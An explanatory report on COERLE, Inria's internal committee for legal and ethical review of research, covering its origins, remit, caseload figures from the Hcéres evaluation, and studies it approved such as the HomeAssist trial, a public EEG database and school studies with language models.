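# Inria's ethics committee COERLE and its review of AI research

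## Why Inria set up its own ethics committee

Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, created its internal ethics committee in 2011 to answer legal and ethical questions raised by its researchers' work, including their work on AI, and to advise the institute's chief executive. The committee is called COERLE, short for Comité opérationnel d'évaluation des risques légaux et éthiques ("operational committee for the assessment of legal and ethical risks").

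Inria began in 1967 as a computing research institute founded by the French government under the Plan Calcul, its programme for a national computer industry. At the end of 2022, some 4,742 people contributed to its work, according to Hcéres' *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2024), a review by the authority that evaluates France's public research bodies. Universities and other partners employed 1,937 of them. The basic unit is the project-team, a group with a renewable four-year term that Inria usually runs jointly with a university, another research organisation or a company. Much of this research, such as work on compilers, needs no human subjects. But a team that builds a brain-computer interface, a social robot or a speech recogniser eventually needs people to try it or supply data for it, and for many of these studies, French law assigns no outside committee to review them.

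### Studies on people that fall outside medicine

French rules on research with human subjects began in medicine. In *Research on human subjects*, Inserm, the national health research institute, traces them to the Huriet-Sérusclat law of 1988, the first in France to govern biomedical studies on people. That law created review committees, which in 2004 became the Comités de protection des personnes, or CPPs. A CPP includes health professionals and patient representatives, and researchers need its favourable opinion before they enrol anyone. The Jardé law of 2012 replaced the old category of "biomedical research" with "research involving human subjects", a phrase that seems to cover every experiment with a volunteer.

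Université catholique de Lille's *Dossier de saisine* (2025), the file for requesting an ethics review at that university, cites the public health code to define the remit of the comités de protection des personnes (CPPs) as research intended to develop biological or medical knowledge. Whether a study needs CPP review therefore depends on its aim. A study of whether a robotic exoskeleton speeds recovery after a stroke would go to a CPP, but a study of whether users find the exoskeleton's controls intuitive may well fall outside the law's scope, even if the same people wear the same machine.

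In Université Paris-Saclay's *POLÉTHIS* (2019), the computer scientist François Yvon described a new research ethics committee and said this line was especially hard to draw in psychology and human physiology. He contrasted the CPPs with the institutional review boards (IRBs) of the English-speaking world, which can give an opinion on research with human participants in any discipline. Two groups had started the discussions that led to the Paris-Saclay committee. One consisted of movement scientists, and the other of information scientists who mostly worked on human-machine interaction or social robotics and were asking for review that the CPPs did not offer them.

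France's national bioethics committee, the CCNE, had seen the same problem in behavioural research by 1993. Its opinion 38 favoured ethics committees attached to the institutions where such research took place, and named Inserm, the universities and the CNRS, the country's largest public research organisation. The CCNE meant this arrangement to last only until Parliament decided whether to create such committees by law. Institutions were still setting up their own committees one by one eighteen years later, when Inria and Grenoble's cognitive scientists each formed one.

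Committees of this sort have less power than a CPP. The Université de Toulouse's committee, for example, gives advisory opinions but does not authorise research, according to its rules (Université de Toulouse, 2024).

### Personal data after 2018

Data protection law covers much more computing research than the law on medical research does, because it applies to any study that records identifiable people. Before 2018, much of an institution's compliance work consisted of declaring planned data processing to France's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), or asking for its authorisation, before the processing began.

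The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, moved most of that work inside the institution. Whoever decides to process personal data is now responsible for that processing. The institution must assess the impact of risky processing beforehand, particularly where it uses new technologies, and a public body must appoint a data protection officer (DPO) to oversee its compliance. Only health research still required prior authorisation, as Université Paris-Saclay explained to its researchers in 2019. Even then, a team didn't need authorisation if its project fully matched one of six reference methodologies that the CNIL had approved and the team declared this to the CNIL.

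Inria's research teams sent its data protection officer 37 requests under the GDPR in 2018 and 189 in 2022, according to Hcéres. Part of that rise probably came from researchers learning that they had to ask.

The GDPR also gives research some latitude, and somebody has to decide how far to use it. A team may reuse data that others collected for a different purpose, because the regulation presumes that research is compatible with that purpose, provided nobody uses the data to make decisions about the person concerned. An institution may restrict participants' rights to see or correct their data if exercising those rights would make the research impossible or seriously hamper it. It must still collect only the data the study strictly needs.

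A study can meet every data protection requirement and still raise other questions, such as whether an experimenter may let a participant believe that a robot is acting on its own when a colleague is steering it, or whether a doctoral student can really refuse to take part in a supervisor's experiment. Université Paris Nanterre tells its researchers that its ethics committee's opinion does not replace that of a CPP or the CNIL, and that they must then consult the DPO. One project can therefore need several opinions, each on a different matter.

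The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Its preamble states that such research should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards, so it is largely up to research institutions to apply those standards to their own projects.

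### Operational committees and the funders who want them

Only some ethics committees review individual projects. In *L'éthique au CNRS, à l'heure du numérique* (Froidevaux, 2016), the AI researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who had just become president of the CNRS ethics committee, COMETS, explained the different roles. COMETS is a reflection committee, which publishes opinions on general questions, such as the social consequences of a technology, and does not rule on individual cases. Ganascia acknowledged that it has only moral force. An operational committee, such as an IRB, checks particular projects against ethical recommendations. Research integrity officers deal with researchers' conduct and receive allegations of fraud or plagiarism.

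This vocabulary was not quite settled in COERLE's early years. In *Les informaticiens et l'éthique du numérique*, the computer scientist Max Dauchet (2014) used a different division, in which an institution's operational committee handled both individual questions of professional conduct and the ethical framing of projects, and certification by an IRB was separate. COERLE is an operational committee under either definition, as its name indicates.

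Ganascia said research institutions wanted such committees because American and European funders insisted on them. The US National Institutes of Health delegated ethics review of the projects it funded to the institutions that housed the laboratories, so a French laboratory with American money needed a committee at its own institution whose procedures met American requirements. The European Union adopted the same principle. After its scientific evaluators have ranked the proposals, ethics reviewers check the successful ones for experiments on people or animals, environmental harm and use of personal data. If they find a possible problem, the project's leaders must either appoint an ethics adviser or submit the project to their own institution's operational committee.

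Applicants for the European Research Council's 2013 starting grants had to complete a 26-item ethics questionnaire, and Dauchet estimated that about a dozen items could apply to digital projects, including those on privacy, neuroscience and military use. More and more scientific publishers also want proof that an ethics body approved a study on human subjects. Université Côte d'Azur (2024) warns its researchers not to wait until the paper is written to seek approval. If a committee finds a fault in a finished study, it is too late to correct it, so the committee cannot give a favourable opinion.

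According to Hcéres, Inria created COERLE to answer questions from its project-teams and advise its chief executive. Inria may also have wanted to keep its researchers eligible for grants, but Dauchet and Ganascia were describing institutions in general, and both wrote after 2011.

### Two reports and two committees

Michel Cosnard, then Inria's chief executive, asked a group of researchers for a report on creating an ethics committee for digital science and technology. Gilles Dowek, David Guiraud, Claude Kirchner, Daniel Le Métayer and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer delivered it in May 2009 as *Rapport sur la création d'un comité d'éthique en Sciences et Technologies du Numérique*. Meanwhile, a COMETS working group under the computer scientist Joseph Mariani was writing about the same questions for the CNRS. According to Ganascia in the interview with Froidevaux, the CNRS group discovered the Inria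 report only as it was finishing its own, dated November 2009. The two groups met and decided to present their results together, which they did in Paris on 11 January 2010.

The title of the Inria report gives its main proposal. *Pour une éthique de la Recherche en Sciences et Technologies de l'Information* (Mariani, 2014) describes the Inria and CNRS reports as having similar conclusions and recommendations, so the CNRS report is the best guide to the reasoning. Mariani's group met ten times over a year and held ten hearings. It found that serious problems with digital technologies tended to come to light only after rapid mass deployment, with examples ranging from spam and large outages to voting machines. Researchers had the methods to think about such consequences while the research was still under way, but too few did.

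The group made eight recommendations, beginning with a national committee on the ethics of computing research. The CNRS, Inria and the other research organisations in the field would share this committee, and its members would come from computing, the humanities, the social sciences and industry. The group also wanted joint projects between computing and the social sciences, more research on topics such as machine ethics, ethics training, public outreach, and an "ethics" heading in the files used to evaluate researchers and laboratories. It told scientists to stop overselling their results. It also asked for easier access to data, including looser legal limits on the use of data for research, because it thought the existing rules, including the CNIL's, took too little account of what researchers needed.

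None of the eight recommendations calls for a committee to review individual projects. Mariani's group had first separated the ethics of how researchers carry out their work from the ethics of the technologies they produce, and a national reflection committee suits the second much better than the first. The heads of the CNRS and Inria also agreed to create the national committee when the reports were presented in January 2010.

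That committee took almost three years to appear. Allistene, the alliance of French digital research organisations, set it up at the end of 2012 as a reflection committee on the ethics of digital research, under the name CERNA. Dauchet, its first president, said it had 19 members, half of them technologists and half from law, philosophy and the social sciences, with one representative each from the CNIL and the CCNE. CERNA took the researcher's point of view and did not consider how technology was used, so it would not discuss the merits of Facebook, for example. Its first subjects were robotics, the use of digital data in research, and anonymity. Mariani's 2014 list of members included five people who had helped write the 2009 reports: Dowek and Kirchner for Inria, and Mariani, Ganascia and Jean-Michel Cornu for the CNRS.

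When CERNA was created, Inria's COERLE was already about a year old and was dealing with the practical side that the national plan had left out. Ganascia and Mariani both trace CERNA to the 2009 reports, but neither traces COERLE to them, so that link is inferred from the timing and the people involved. Kirchner, who co-wrote the Inria report, later presided over COERLE and CERNA, according to a biographical note from the CCNE. Kirchner also directed the CNPEN, the pilot committee that preceded today's permanent national committee for digital ethics, the CCNEN.

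CERNA later recommended that research institutions set up their own operational ethics committees. The CNRS, Inria's partner in the 2010 agreement, was slower to do so. In 2016 Ganascia said that the CNRS had begun considering operational committees and should reach a result quickly. But after a seminar in December 2020, the scientific council of its computing institute was still asking the CNRS for a contact point where researchers could take operational ethics problems.

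## What official reports say about the committee's remit, procedure and caseload

After the December 2020 ethics seminar, the CNRS scientific council was still asking for an ethics contact point. It also wanted local research ethics committees to handle digital projects more expertly, and suggested COERLE as an inspiration in its *Recommandations résultant du séminaire « Éthique »*, which all 21 voting members adopted in February 2021. It did not say which of COERLE's practices the committees should copy. Claude Kirchner, COERLE's first president, had been one of the four speakers at the seminar, which may help to explain the suggestion.

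The main official description of COERLE is one paragraph in the Hcéres evaluation of March 2024, in a section on responsible research, with some criticism further down. A panel of nine experts, chaired by Jean Chambaz, a former president of Sorbonne Université, assessed the whole institute from 2018 to 2022. The panel used Inria's self-evaluation and 47 interviews from a three-day visit in October 2023, and it met members of COERLE. Much of the paragraph on the committee probably follows Inria's own account.

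### What the committee does

COERLE is central to what Inria calls an "integrated approach to risk management", which also covers professional conduct, research integrity, computer security, data protection and defence. According to Hcéres, the committee advises project-teams on the legal and ethical questions their work raises and briefs the chief executive on them. It sets technical requirements for how teams carry out their research. It also gives opinions on the ethical issues in research projects and on the release of software and research data.

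Hcéres gave no examples of technical requirements. Researchers studying brain signals might, for example, be required to store the recordings separately from the participants' names. Computer security researchers might be required to run malware only on machines with no network connection.

The panel said that COERLE does this work particularly in cybersecurity, robotics, human-machine interaction and AI, and more generally in any research that involves human beings. This wording leaves unclear whether COERLE would review a team's project if it trained a model on public text without human participants. Being in the field of AI might be enough, or the project might also have to involve human beings. The team could still come to COERLE later, when it wanted to publish the model or the data.

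Opinions on release deal with a different danger from opinions on experiments, because the people at risk may have had no part in the study. A tool that finds security flaws can help attackers, for instance, and a team can't recall a program once others have copied it. Inria's teams produced about 1,000 pieces of software in 2022, and the institute licensed 537 of them for distribution, 462 as free software. COERLE received 52 ethics referrals that year, so even if each had concerned a different piece of software, the committee would have examined fewer than one in ten of the 537. Unless COERLE counts releases separately, somebody at Inria decides which ones it needs to see, and Hcéres did not explain who or how.

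### From referral to opinion

A review starts when a project-team sends COERLE a referral, or *saisine*. Hcéres did not describe the file or say how many members read it or how long they take. It also did not say whether a team must ask for review, or whether it may go ahead after an unfavourable opinion. The panel describes the committee's role as advice, which suggests that its opinions are not binding, although technical requirements sound firmer than advice. Since COERLE also briefs the chief executive, a team would probably hesitate to ignore its opinions, whatever their formal status.

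Requests to ethics committees at other institutes give some idea of what such a file contains. Applicants to the *Comité d'éthique des projets de recherche* at INRAE, the national institute for agricultural and environmental research, complete a request form using their earlier self-assessment of the project. They attach the documents an ethics reviewer needs, such as information sheets and consent forms. COERLE could hardly judge a study with volunteers without similar documents, but a request to release a dataset would require different ones.

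Hcéres did not name COERLE's chair or members, or say how Inria chooses them or whether any come from outside the institute. A CCNE biographical note says that Kirchner, the first president, held the post from 2012 to 2018 and was Inria's general delegate for research and technology transfer from 2010 to 2014. The presidency began a year after the creation date that Hcéres gives, perhaps because the committee took some time to start work. For about its first two years, COERLE's president was therefore also one of the senior managers responsible for Inria's research. This must have given the committee a good knowledge of the teams and easy access to the chief executive, but it was a weak guarantee of independence, particularly for a project that management wanted to succeed.

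### What Inserm and a Toulouse laboratory publish

Inserm's review committee covers much the same legal gap as COERLE. According to Inserm, it mostly gives opinions on projects that fall outside the French law on research involving human subjects but still need an ethics review, for example because a funder requires one. Its remit includes health research, the social sciences and the humanities.

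Inserm's *Ethics Evaluation Committee (CEEI/IRB)* names the chair, Christine Dosquet, a physician and researcher, and lists the other members with their affiliations, so researchers can find out who will judge their projects before submitting them. The members include sociologists, an anthropologist, a biostatistician, a health lawyer, two patient researchers and a representative of an alliance for rare diseases. Inserm's chief executive appoints them, and the committee belongs administratively to the institute's general management, but Inserm states that the committee's organisation and decisions are entirely independent. Inserm has also registered the committee with the US Department of Health as an institutional review board, under a public number, so American funders and journals can easily recognise it. COERLE also works inside the institute whose research it reviews, but Hcéres made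 no comparable statement about COERLE's independence.

CLERIT is closer to COERLE in subject and much smaller. It is the ethics committee of IRIT, a computing research laboratory in Toulouse. IRIT's *Comité d’éthique CLERIT* gives the committee's rules and lists the members appointed in July 2016. The rules cover, for CLERIT, most of the points that Hcéres left open about COERLE. Referral was optional. A team had to explain its aims, methods and potential risks in writing, and at least three members had to take part in each opinion. Members examined the purpose of the research, its methods, the selection of participants, their free and informed consent, and the protection of their data. They could not give an opinion on projects they led. The committee published its written opinions on the laboratory's website.

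Under the rules, an opinion showed mainly that the researcher had consulted other professionals and that the project as described met the ethical principles IRIT followed. The researcher remained responsible for the study.

All nine members of CLERIT came from the laboratory, and one was a doctoral student. The teams that did this kind of research proposed members, IRIT's management appointed them for two years at a time, and the members elected their president. They would have understood a study of speech recognition without much explanation, but they were judging close colleagues, and the committee had no patient or lay members. Inserm's committee has a wider mix of people but less computing expertise. COERLE could in principle combine the strengths of both, since Inria is large enough to find specialists from outside the team under review. Hcéres' paragraph doesn't include the membership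 details needed to tell whether it does.

### A growing caseload

According to Hcéres, project-teams sent COERLE 22 ethics referrals in 2018 and 52 in 2022, about 2.4 times as many. GDPR referrals to Inria's data protection officer grew faster over the same period.

| Referrals | 2018 | 2022 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics referrals to COERLE | 22 | 52 | about 2.4 times |
| GDPR referrals to the data protection officer | 37 | 189 | about 5.1 times |

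The second comparison exaggerates the growth if teams began sending GDPR referrals only when the regulation took effect in late May 2018, because the first count would then cover only about seven months. At that pace, a full year would have brought about 61 referrals, and the increase to 2022 would be roughly threefold, which is still faster than the growth in ethics referrals. By 2022 the data protection officer was receiving more than three requests for each one that COERLE received. This is not surprising, because many projects record personal data without raising any other ethical concern.

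Hcéres did not explain the rise in ethics referrals. Teams may have been doing more research with volunteers, or more of them may have learned that the committee existed. Inria runs awareness sessions on the GDPR and offers doctoral students courses on research ethics and integrity in French and English. Journals and funders were also asking for ethics opinions more often. Growth in staff can explain only a little of the rise. Inria recruited 182 permanent researchers between 2018 and 2022, up from 99 in the previous five years, but both numbers are small for an institute of its size.

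With figures for only two years, it is also impossible to tell whether the caseload rose steadily or suddenly. Inria launched more than 30 projects against Covid-19 between mid-March and early May 2020, some of them using hospital data, and it led the development of StopCovid, the government's contact-tracing app. This work could easily have led to a surge in referrals in 2020, but Hcéres published no count for that year.

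The counts cover only requests, so they do not show how many projects COERLE approved, refused or sent back for changes, or how many teams gave up. They also do not separate studies with volunteers from software releases, or show what share of requests concerned AI. That share would be hard to calculate because a project such as a social robot that learns from its users belongs to robotics, human-machine interaction and AI.

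It is unclear how many studies the 52 referrals cover. The CNRS scientific council wanted ethics committees to allow "umbrella" approvals, in which one opinion covers a series of similar, non-interventional studies. If COERLE works this way, the 52 referrals could cover many more than 52 experiments. The most useful missing figure may be the number of Inria studies that should have gone to the committee, because without it nobody can tell whether the committee saw most of them or only a small share.

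Hcéres' series stops in 2022. Inria's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) has chapters on subjects including AI, robotics, defence and the Olympic Games, but none on ethics review or compliance.

### The evaluators' objection to "compliance"

Hcéres found Inria's arrangements active and well integrated, and noted its close relations with the CNIL and with national advisory bodies. The panel was surprised that Inria, in its self-evaluation, described the purpose of all this work as bringing the institute into compliance (the *mise en conformité d'Inria*). It replied that ethics is more than conformity with existing rules. It thought Inria should also help consider how those rules ought to change and what new ethical questions are emerging, including from current developments in AI. It regretted that the self-evaluation had so little on either.

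Elsewhere in its report, the panel cited a June 2023 CNPEN opinion on generative AI as a sign that it was urgent to anticipate and steer some AI research. A compliance check cannot do this on its own, because it compares a project with existing rules.

Some French ethics committees leave legal compliance out of their work. INRAE's committee neither checks nor certifies that a project is legal, and tells researchers that they can deal with the legal formalities in parallel. CNRS Sciences humaines & sociales' *Comité d’éthique opérationnel* leaves such checks to bodies like the data protection officer or the legal department, and helps researchers assess how well they have answered the ethical questions in their project. COERLE's name, by contrast, includes both legal and ethical risks. A combined review can be convenient for researchers, who often cannot tell at first whether a problem is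 legal or ethical. But reviewers with limited time may settle the legal points, which have clearer answers, and treat the ethical ones as a formality.

Hcéres did not show that this had happened at COERLE. It objected to how Inria described its whole system of risk management, and its report does not assess individual COERLE opinions. The report lists the ethical issues in research projects among the committee's functions, which goes beyond compliance. Inria had also supported broader thinking about digital ethics outside the institute by providing resources to launch the CNPEN. The criticism therefore applies more to Inria's management than to COERLE, because an operational committee examines projects and has no particular duty to rethink the rules. Still, COERLE is well placed to notice where the rules no longer fit, since it sees new AI projects before anyone else outside the team.

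### Separating two posts

*Pourquoi l'éthique du numérique* (Kirchner, 2020), an abstract and biography for an online seminar, lists Kirchner as COERLE's first president and Inria's research integrity officer, both until 2018. The guide *Intégrité scientifique* explains that French research institutions must appoint an integrity officer, whose duties are set out in the country's research code. Inria later announced that it would give the two posts to different people. Hcéres approved of this in 2024, which suggests that one person still held both posts, or held both again, after Kirchner left them.

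The jobs of COERLE president and research integrity officer do not combine well. The president helps teams plan a study, usually before it begins, and needs them to be open about what might go wrong. An integrity officer receives allegations against researchers, often after the work is finished. In the interview with Froidevaux, Ganascia counted failure to follow procedures in experiments on people as a form of misconduct, alongside fabrication and plagiarism. So if someone accused a team of ignoring COERLE's requirements, a person who held both posts would have to handle a complaint about a study they had helped to review. The conflict of interest would be worse if the complaint was that COERLE had approved a bad protocol.

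Hcéres gave a different reason for its support, saying that Inria needed a more ambitious policy on research integrity. The self-evaluation had given the panel no information on how Inria detected or handled misconduct. A separate officer would at least have more time for that work.

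## What studies approved by the committee show about its review

COERLE's reasoning is not public, so most of what outsiders can learn about its opinions comes from papers about studies it approved. These papers usually contain an approval statement, a sentence or two in the methods section that names the committee and sometimes gives an approval number. The statement doesn't include why the committee approved the study or whether it asked for changes. But the rest of the paper describes the approved study, sometimes down to the individual questionnaire items, which gives some idea of the risks the committee will tolerate.

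### HomeAssist and the limits of medical review

*Effectiveness of an Ambient Assisted Living (HomeAssist) Platform* (Sauzéon, Edjolo and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of HomeAssist, a set of sensors and tablet apps for frail older people who want to go on living at home. The trial began in south-west France in 2017. Everyone who received the system was at least 65 and lived alone. The team placed motion sensors around the home, contact sensors on doors and drawers, and meters on appliances such as the coffee maker. There were sensors in the bedroom, bathroom and toilet. The software used the signals to work out whether the person had got up, washed, dressed and eaten as usual. A tablet showed the results each day as traffic lights, with red for any activity below half the expected level, and the person could choose to send this report to a caregiver.

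The trial was quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not choose at random who got the system. They compared volunteers who had it with people of similar age, also living alone, from two older studies of ageing. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the volunteers coped better with everyday tasks after 12 months. They visited 490 people and enrolled 131, aged 70 to 93. Only 73 completed the year, and they were compared with 474 controls. The people who dropped out were older and had less schooling, so those who stayed may have found the technology easier to live with.

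Three bodies considered the plan for the volunteers. A CPP found that it fell outside the rules on biomedical research and routine care. The CNIL and COERLE both approved it, on the grounds that it protected the participants and their data. The CPP's decision was not clear-cut, because the study's main aim was independence in daily life, but Sauzéon and colleagues call it a clinical trial and measured frailty, memory and hospital admissions. The CPP was applying the older category of "biomedical research", which the Jardé law replaced, and a CPP might decide differently today. After the CPP declined, only COERLE was left to review the ethics of the study beyond data protection.

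The study raised ethical concerns because the system monitored people in their bathrooms, and some of them had early memory problems or relied on the relatives who would receive the reports. The team excluded anyone with dementia and required a minimum score on a standard test of mental function. A trained clinician explained the study at the person's home, advised them to have someone they trusted present, and gave them seven days to decide. Users could pause the notifications, for instance when they had a visitor. An outside board of 12 members met at least once a year to monitor participants' safety and well-being.

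Some risks remained. A relative at the consent visit can reassure an older person but can also pressure them to agree, and the team was recruiting the relative at the same time. The second tablet ran commercial apps such as Skype and Facebook, whose security the researchers admitted they could not fully control. They also hoped the results would support a start-up to sell the system, and participants who wanted to keep it for a second year had to pay 20 euros a month for the internet connection. COERLE evidently found all this acceptable, perhaps because the participants could understand what they were agreeing to and had time to refuse. After the eligibility visit, 83 people declined to take part.

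### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands. In the studies that COERLE approved in Bordeaux, electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical signals (electroencephalography, or EEG). The user imagined an action, such as moving the left hand, and a machine-learning program trained on that person's earlier signals tried to recognise it. The user then saw a blue bar that grew longer with the program's level of confidence that it had recognised the right action.

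In *Predicting Mental Imagery-Based BCI Performance from Personality, Cognitive Profile and Neurophysiological Patterns* (2015), Jeunet, N'Kaoua and colleagues investigated why an estimated 15 to 30% of people seem unable to control a brain-computer interface (BCI). Eighteen university students attended six sessions of about two hours each, on different days. They imagined moving their left hand, mentally rotated a shape or did subtractions, and the interface was meant to identify which of the three tasks they were doing. They also took tests of intelligence, memory, anxiety and personality. Students who were good at mental rotation controlled the interface better, and a model using the questionnaire scores predicted performance with an average error of less than three points.

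The students signed a consent form and received 100 euros at the end, or roughly 8 euros an hour. The payment is too small to tempt many people into a risk they would otherwise refuse, but it could discourage someone from leaving after the fourth session if leaving early meant losing the money.

The approval statement describes COERLE as "the legal authorities of Inria Bordeaux Sud-Ouest" and gives the number 2015-004. COERLE serves the whole institute, but this description makes it sound like the legal department of one research centre. Jeunet and colleagues add that the study satisfied Inria's ethical rules and principles, without naming any. Researchers write these statements themselves, so the wording is weak evidence of the committee's status or criteria.

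A later project by some of the same researchers is much better documented. In *A large EEG database with users' profile information*, Dreyer, Roc and colleagues (2023) published recordings from 87 people, collected under COERLE approval 2018-13. Most of the data came from two experiments. The first had 60 participants and examined whether the gender of the experimenter and the participant affected how well people learned to use the interface. The second had 21 participants and examined the range of brain-wave frequencies the program used. Six more people did one of the experiments later.

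A single approval number thus covers at least two experiments with different research questions. This supports the idea that the 52 referrals in 2022 covered more than 52 experiments. The number also fits the official count of 22 files received in 2018. If COERLE numbers its files in order each year, this one was the thirteenth.

### Risks and safeguards in the EEG database

Dreyer and colleagues give enough detail for readers to analyze the risks a reviewer would have had to consider. They do not say which safeguards COERLE asked for and which the team had already planned.

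Consent was fairly thorough. Participants signed a form agreeing to take part and to share their data. The researchers told them they could stop at any time without giving a reason, and that the team intended to anonymise the recordings and put them on an open platform. In the larger experiment, the experimenters and participants did not know each other, which made it easier to refuse. The experimenters also gave consent, since they too were subjects of the research and took the same personality test.

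The order of events is less reassuring, because participants filled in two questionnaires at home, including the long personality test, a couple of days before the session but signed the consent form only when they arrived. Unless they had already agreed to something online, the team collected these answers before they had formally consented. All 87 agreed to share their data, but it is unclear whether they could have taken part otherwise. If sharing was a condition, they needed to know this before they answered the first question.

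The sham feedback was a small deception. The program needs examples of a person's brain signals before it can recognise them, so it could not give real feedback during the first two of the six runs. In those runs, participants saw a moving blue bar whose length came from a recording of someone else. The team wanted the screen to look the same in all six runs, because a change in what people saw might have changed their brain signals. A participant who trusted the bar could have changed strategy for no reason or decided that they were doing badly.

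The fake feedback probably did little harm, and Jeunet and colleagues had already used sham feedback in the first run of the study that COERLE approved in 2015. The usual remedy for deception is to tell participants about it no later than the end of the experiment. Dreyer and colleagues report that the experimenters explained the feedback beforehand and debriefed participants for about eight minutes at the end, but do not make clear whether anyone told them that the first bars were fake. This matters a little more because the real feedback could also be discouraging, as 55% of participants did no better than chance.

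The questionnaires may have carried more risk than the electrodes. The personality test has 185 questions and scores 16 traits, including dominance, emotional stability and apprehension. Other forms asked about epilepsy, migraine, attention disorders, alcohol, tobacco and recent medication. The GDPR gives health data special protection.

The team had a scientific reason for asking so much. Earlier work had linked some personality scores to how well people control an interface, and Dreyer and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.7 between control and mental rotation. Sleep, coffee and medicines can plausibly affect brain signals too. But a reviewer might have asked whether the team needed to publish the description of each person's medication, which has its own column in the published spreadsheet.

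That spreadsheet makes the promise of full anonymity hard to keep. A number replaces each name, but the same row contains the person's gender, education, handedness, eyesight, manual hobbies and answers about health. A stranger would have trouble identifying anyone from this, but a colleague who knew that someone had taken part might manage it, especially as the team also recorded unusual events. One man had to leave before the last two runs, and a friend who remembered that could find his row and read his personality scores. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, so removing the names may not be enough. The team could have lowered the risk by deleting the free-text answers or grouping rare ones together, though this would have made the data somewhat less useful for later research.

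The files are on Zenodo, an open repository, and public release makes any such mistake permanent, as it does with software. Dreyer and colleagues hope that others will use the data to train classifiers that work across many users or account for a user's profile, and to study how brain signals vary with that profile. Someone could also try to infer personality from the brain signals, a use participants may not have had in mind when they consented.

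The team still had good reasons to publish the database. It holds about 70 hours of recordings, and the team believed it was the largest of its kind to include both brain signals and user profiles. The European Research Council, which funded the project, was running a pilot programme for open research data. But judging by the approval number, COERLE seems to have approved these studies about five years before the release. The committee may have seen only a plan to share the data, while much of the risk to anonymity depends on which columns the finished spreadsheet includes.

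### Children and language models

Unlike the programs in these interfaces, which could only sort brain signals into two or three classes, a language model can produce almost any text, and its user may be a child. Inria's Flowers team in Bordeaux has run several school studies with language models or their simpler predecessors. The researchers include Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who co-wrote the 2009 Inria report on creating an ethics committee, and Hélène Sauzéon, who led the HomeAssist paper. They presumably know COERLE well, but it is not always clear from their papers who reviewed a study.

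Alaimi, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Pedagogical Agents for Fostering Question-Asking Skills in Children*, tested an on-screen agent with 95 pupils at a French primary school. The agent gave the children answers and the opening words of questions, and they had to think of questions to match. Afterwards they could think of an average of 9.0 questions about a short text in one minute, up from 6.8 before. The researchers had prepared the prompts, so the agent could not produce unexpected, unsuitable content. They named no ethics committee and mentioned only that the school timetable and "ethics guidelines" for studies with children had limited the experiment to three days. COERLE may have reviewed the study, but the paper does not establish this.

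*GPT-3-driven pedagogical agents for training children's curious question-asking skills* (2022) describes a study with 75 children aged 9 and 10. Because writing prompts by hand is slow, Rania Abdelghani and other researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce the prompts for training the children to ask questions. They kept the model offline and had people check its output, so no child dealt with GPT-3 directly. This was a sensible precaution because the model could easily produce false or offensive text.

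"The institute's ethics committee" approved the study under certificate 2019-23. The institute is probably Inria, and the number has the same format as the EEG database's, 2018-13, so the committee was probably COERLE. If "2019" is a year, the certificate is older than GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. The committee may have approved a whole series of studies with question-asking agents, or the team may have obtained an amendment under the old number. Knowing which would be useful because replacing handwritten prompts with generated ones changes the risk to children, even when the screen looks the same.

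By 2026 the researchers were letting older pupils use chatbots directly. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 116 pupils in a French middle school worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Of these pupils, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, and 40 had not. The exercises came from *Investigating Middle School Students’ Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), in which pupils gave deep and accurate explanations in only about half of the tasks.

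Each problem came with a suggested prompt for the chatbot, and half of these prompts left out important information. The pupils did not know this, so it was a mild deception, like the sham feedback. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% for the other pupils. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others.

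Parents consented and the pupils agreed to take part. The pupils used no personal accounts, and the researchers told them not to type in personal information. Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations and recorded no demographic details except the pupils' grade. As a result, they could not test whether the workshop worked equally well for girls and boys, and they had no record to consult if a chatbot had told a 13-year-old something harmful. A committee reviewing a study like this has to choose between protecting pupils' privacy and being able to check what the model told them, and in this case privacy took priority.

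An institutional ethics committee approved the study, but the researchers withheld the committee's name to stay anonymous during double-blind peer review. Five of the six authors work at Inria in Bordeaux, so the committee could plausibly be COERLE, but it could also be a university committee.

### Projects without an approval statement

Published papers describe only the projects that COERLE approved. A study usually produces no paper if the committee refuses it or asks for so many changes that the team gives up. An approval statement also looks the same whether the committee accepted the protocol at once or sent it back several times. The seven days that HomeAssist gave people to decide could have been COERLE's idea or the normal practice of a team used to working with older people. Approved studies that fail may also go unpublished.

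All three papers that name COERLE have lead authors in Bordeaux, and Fabien Lotte co-wrote both of the papers on brain-computer interfaces. These researchers probably knew what the committee expected and prepared their files accordingly. A team making its first referral, or one working on malware, might have a very different experience.

AI research without human participants is even harder to trace. A team that trains a model on existing text or images seldom includes an approval statement in its paper. The team may have consulted COERLE about personal data in the training set or possible misuse of the model and had no reason to mention it, or it may never have consulted the committee. Outsiders could tell which if COERLE published its opinions, as the Toulouse laboratory's committee did, or even a yearly list of the projects it had reviewed.

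## How the committee relates to France's national and university ethics bodies

COERLE gives opinions on particular Inria projects, while France's national committees for digital ethics give opinions on whole technologies, such as generative AI or brain-computer interfaces. The official documents on the national committees describe no formal link with COERLE. There are personal links, though, and COERLE's chair joined the current national committee in 2025.

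### From a pilot committee to a permanent one

The first of these national committees, the CNPEN, began work in December 2019 on the prime minister's initiative. The CCNE, the national bioethics committee, hosted it, and Inria contributed resources to the launch. The CNPEN published nine opinions, on subjects including chatbots, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. It wrote some of them, including one on AI in medical diagnosis, jointly with the CCNE.

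A decree of 23 May 2024 replaced the pilot with a permanent committee, the CCNEN. President Emmanuel Macron appointed Claude Kirchner to chair it in February 2025. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and the Cour de cassation, its highest civil and criminal court, each supplied a member that spring. The prime minister named the other 18 in September, more than 15 months after the decree.

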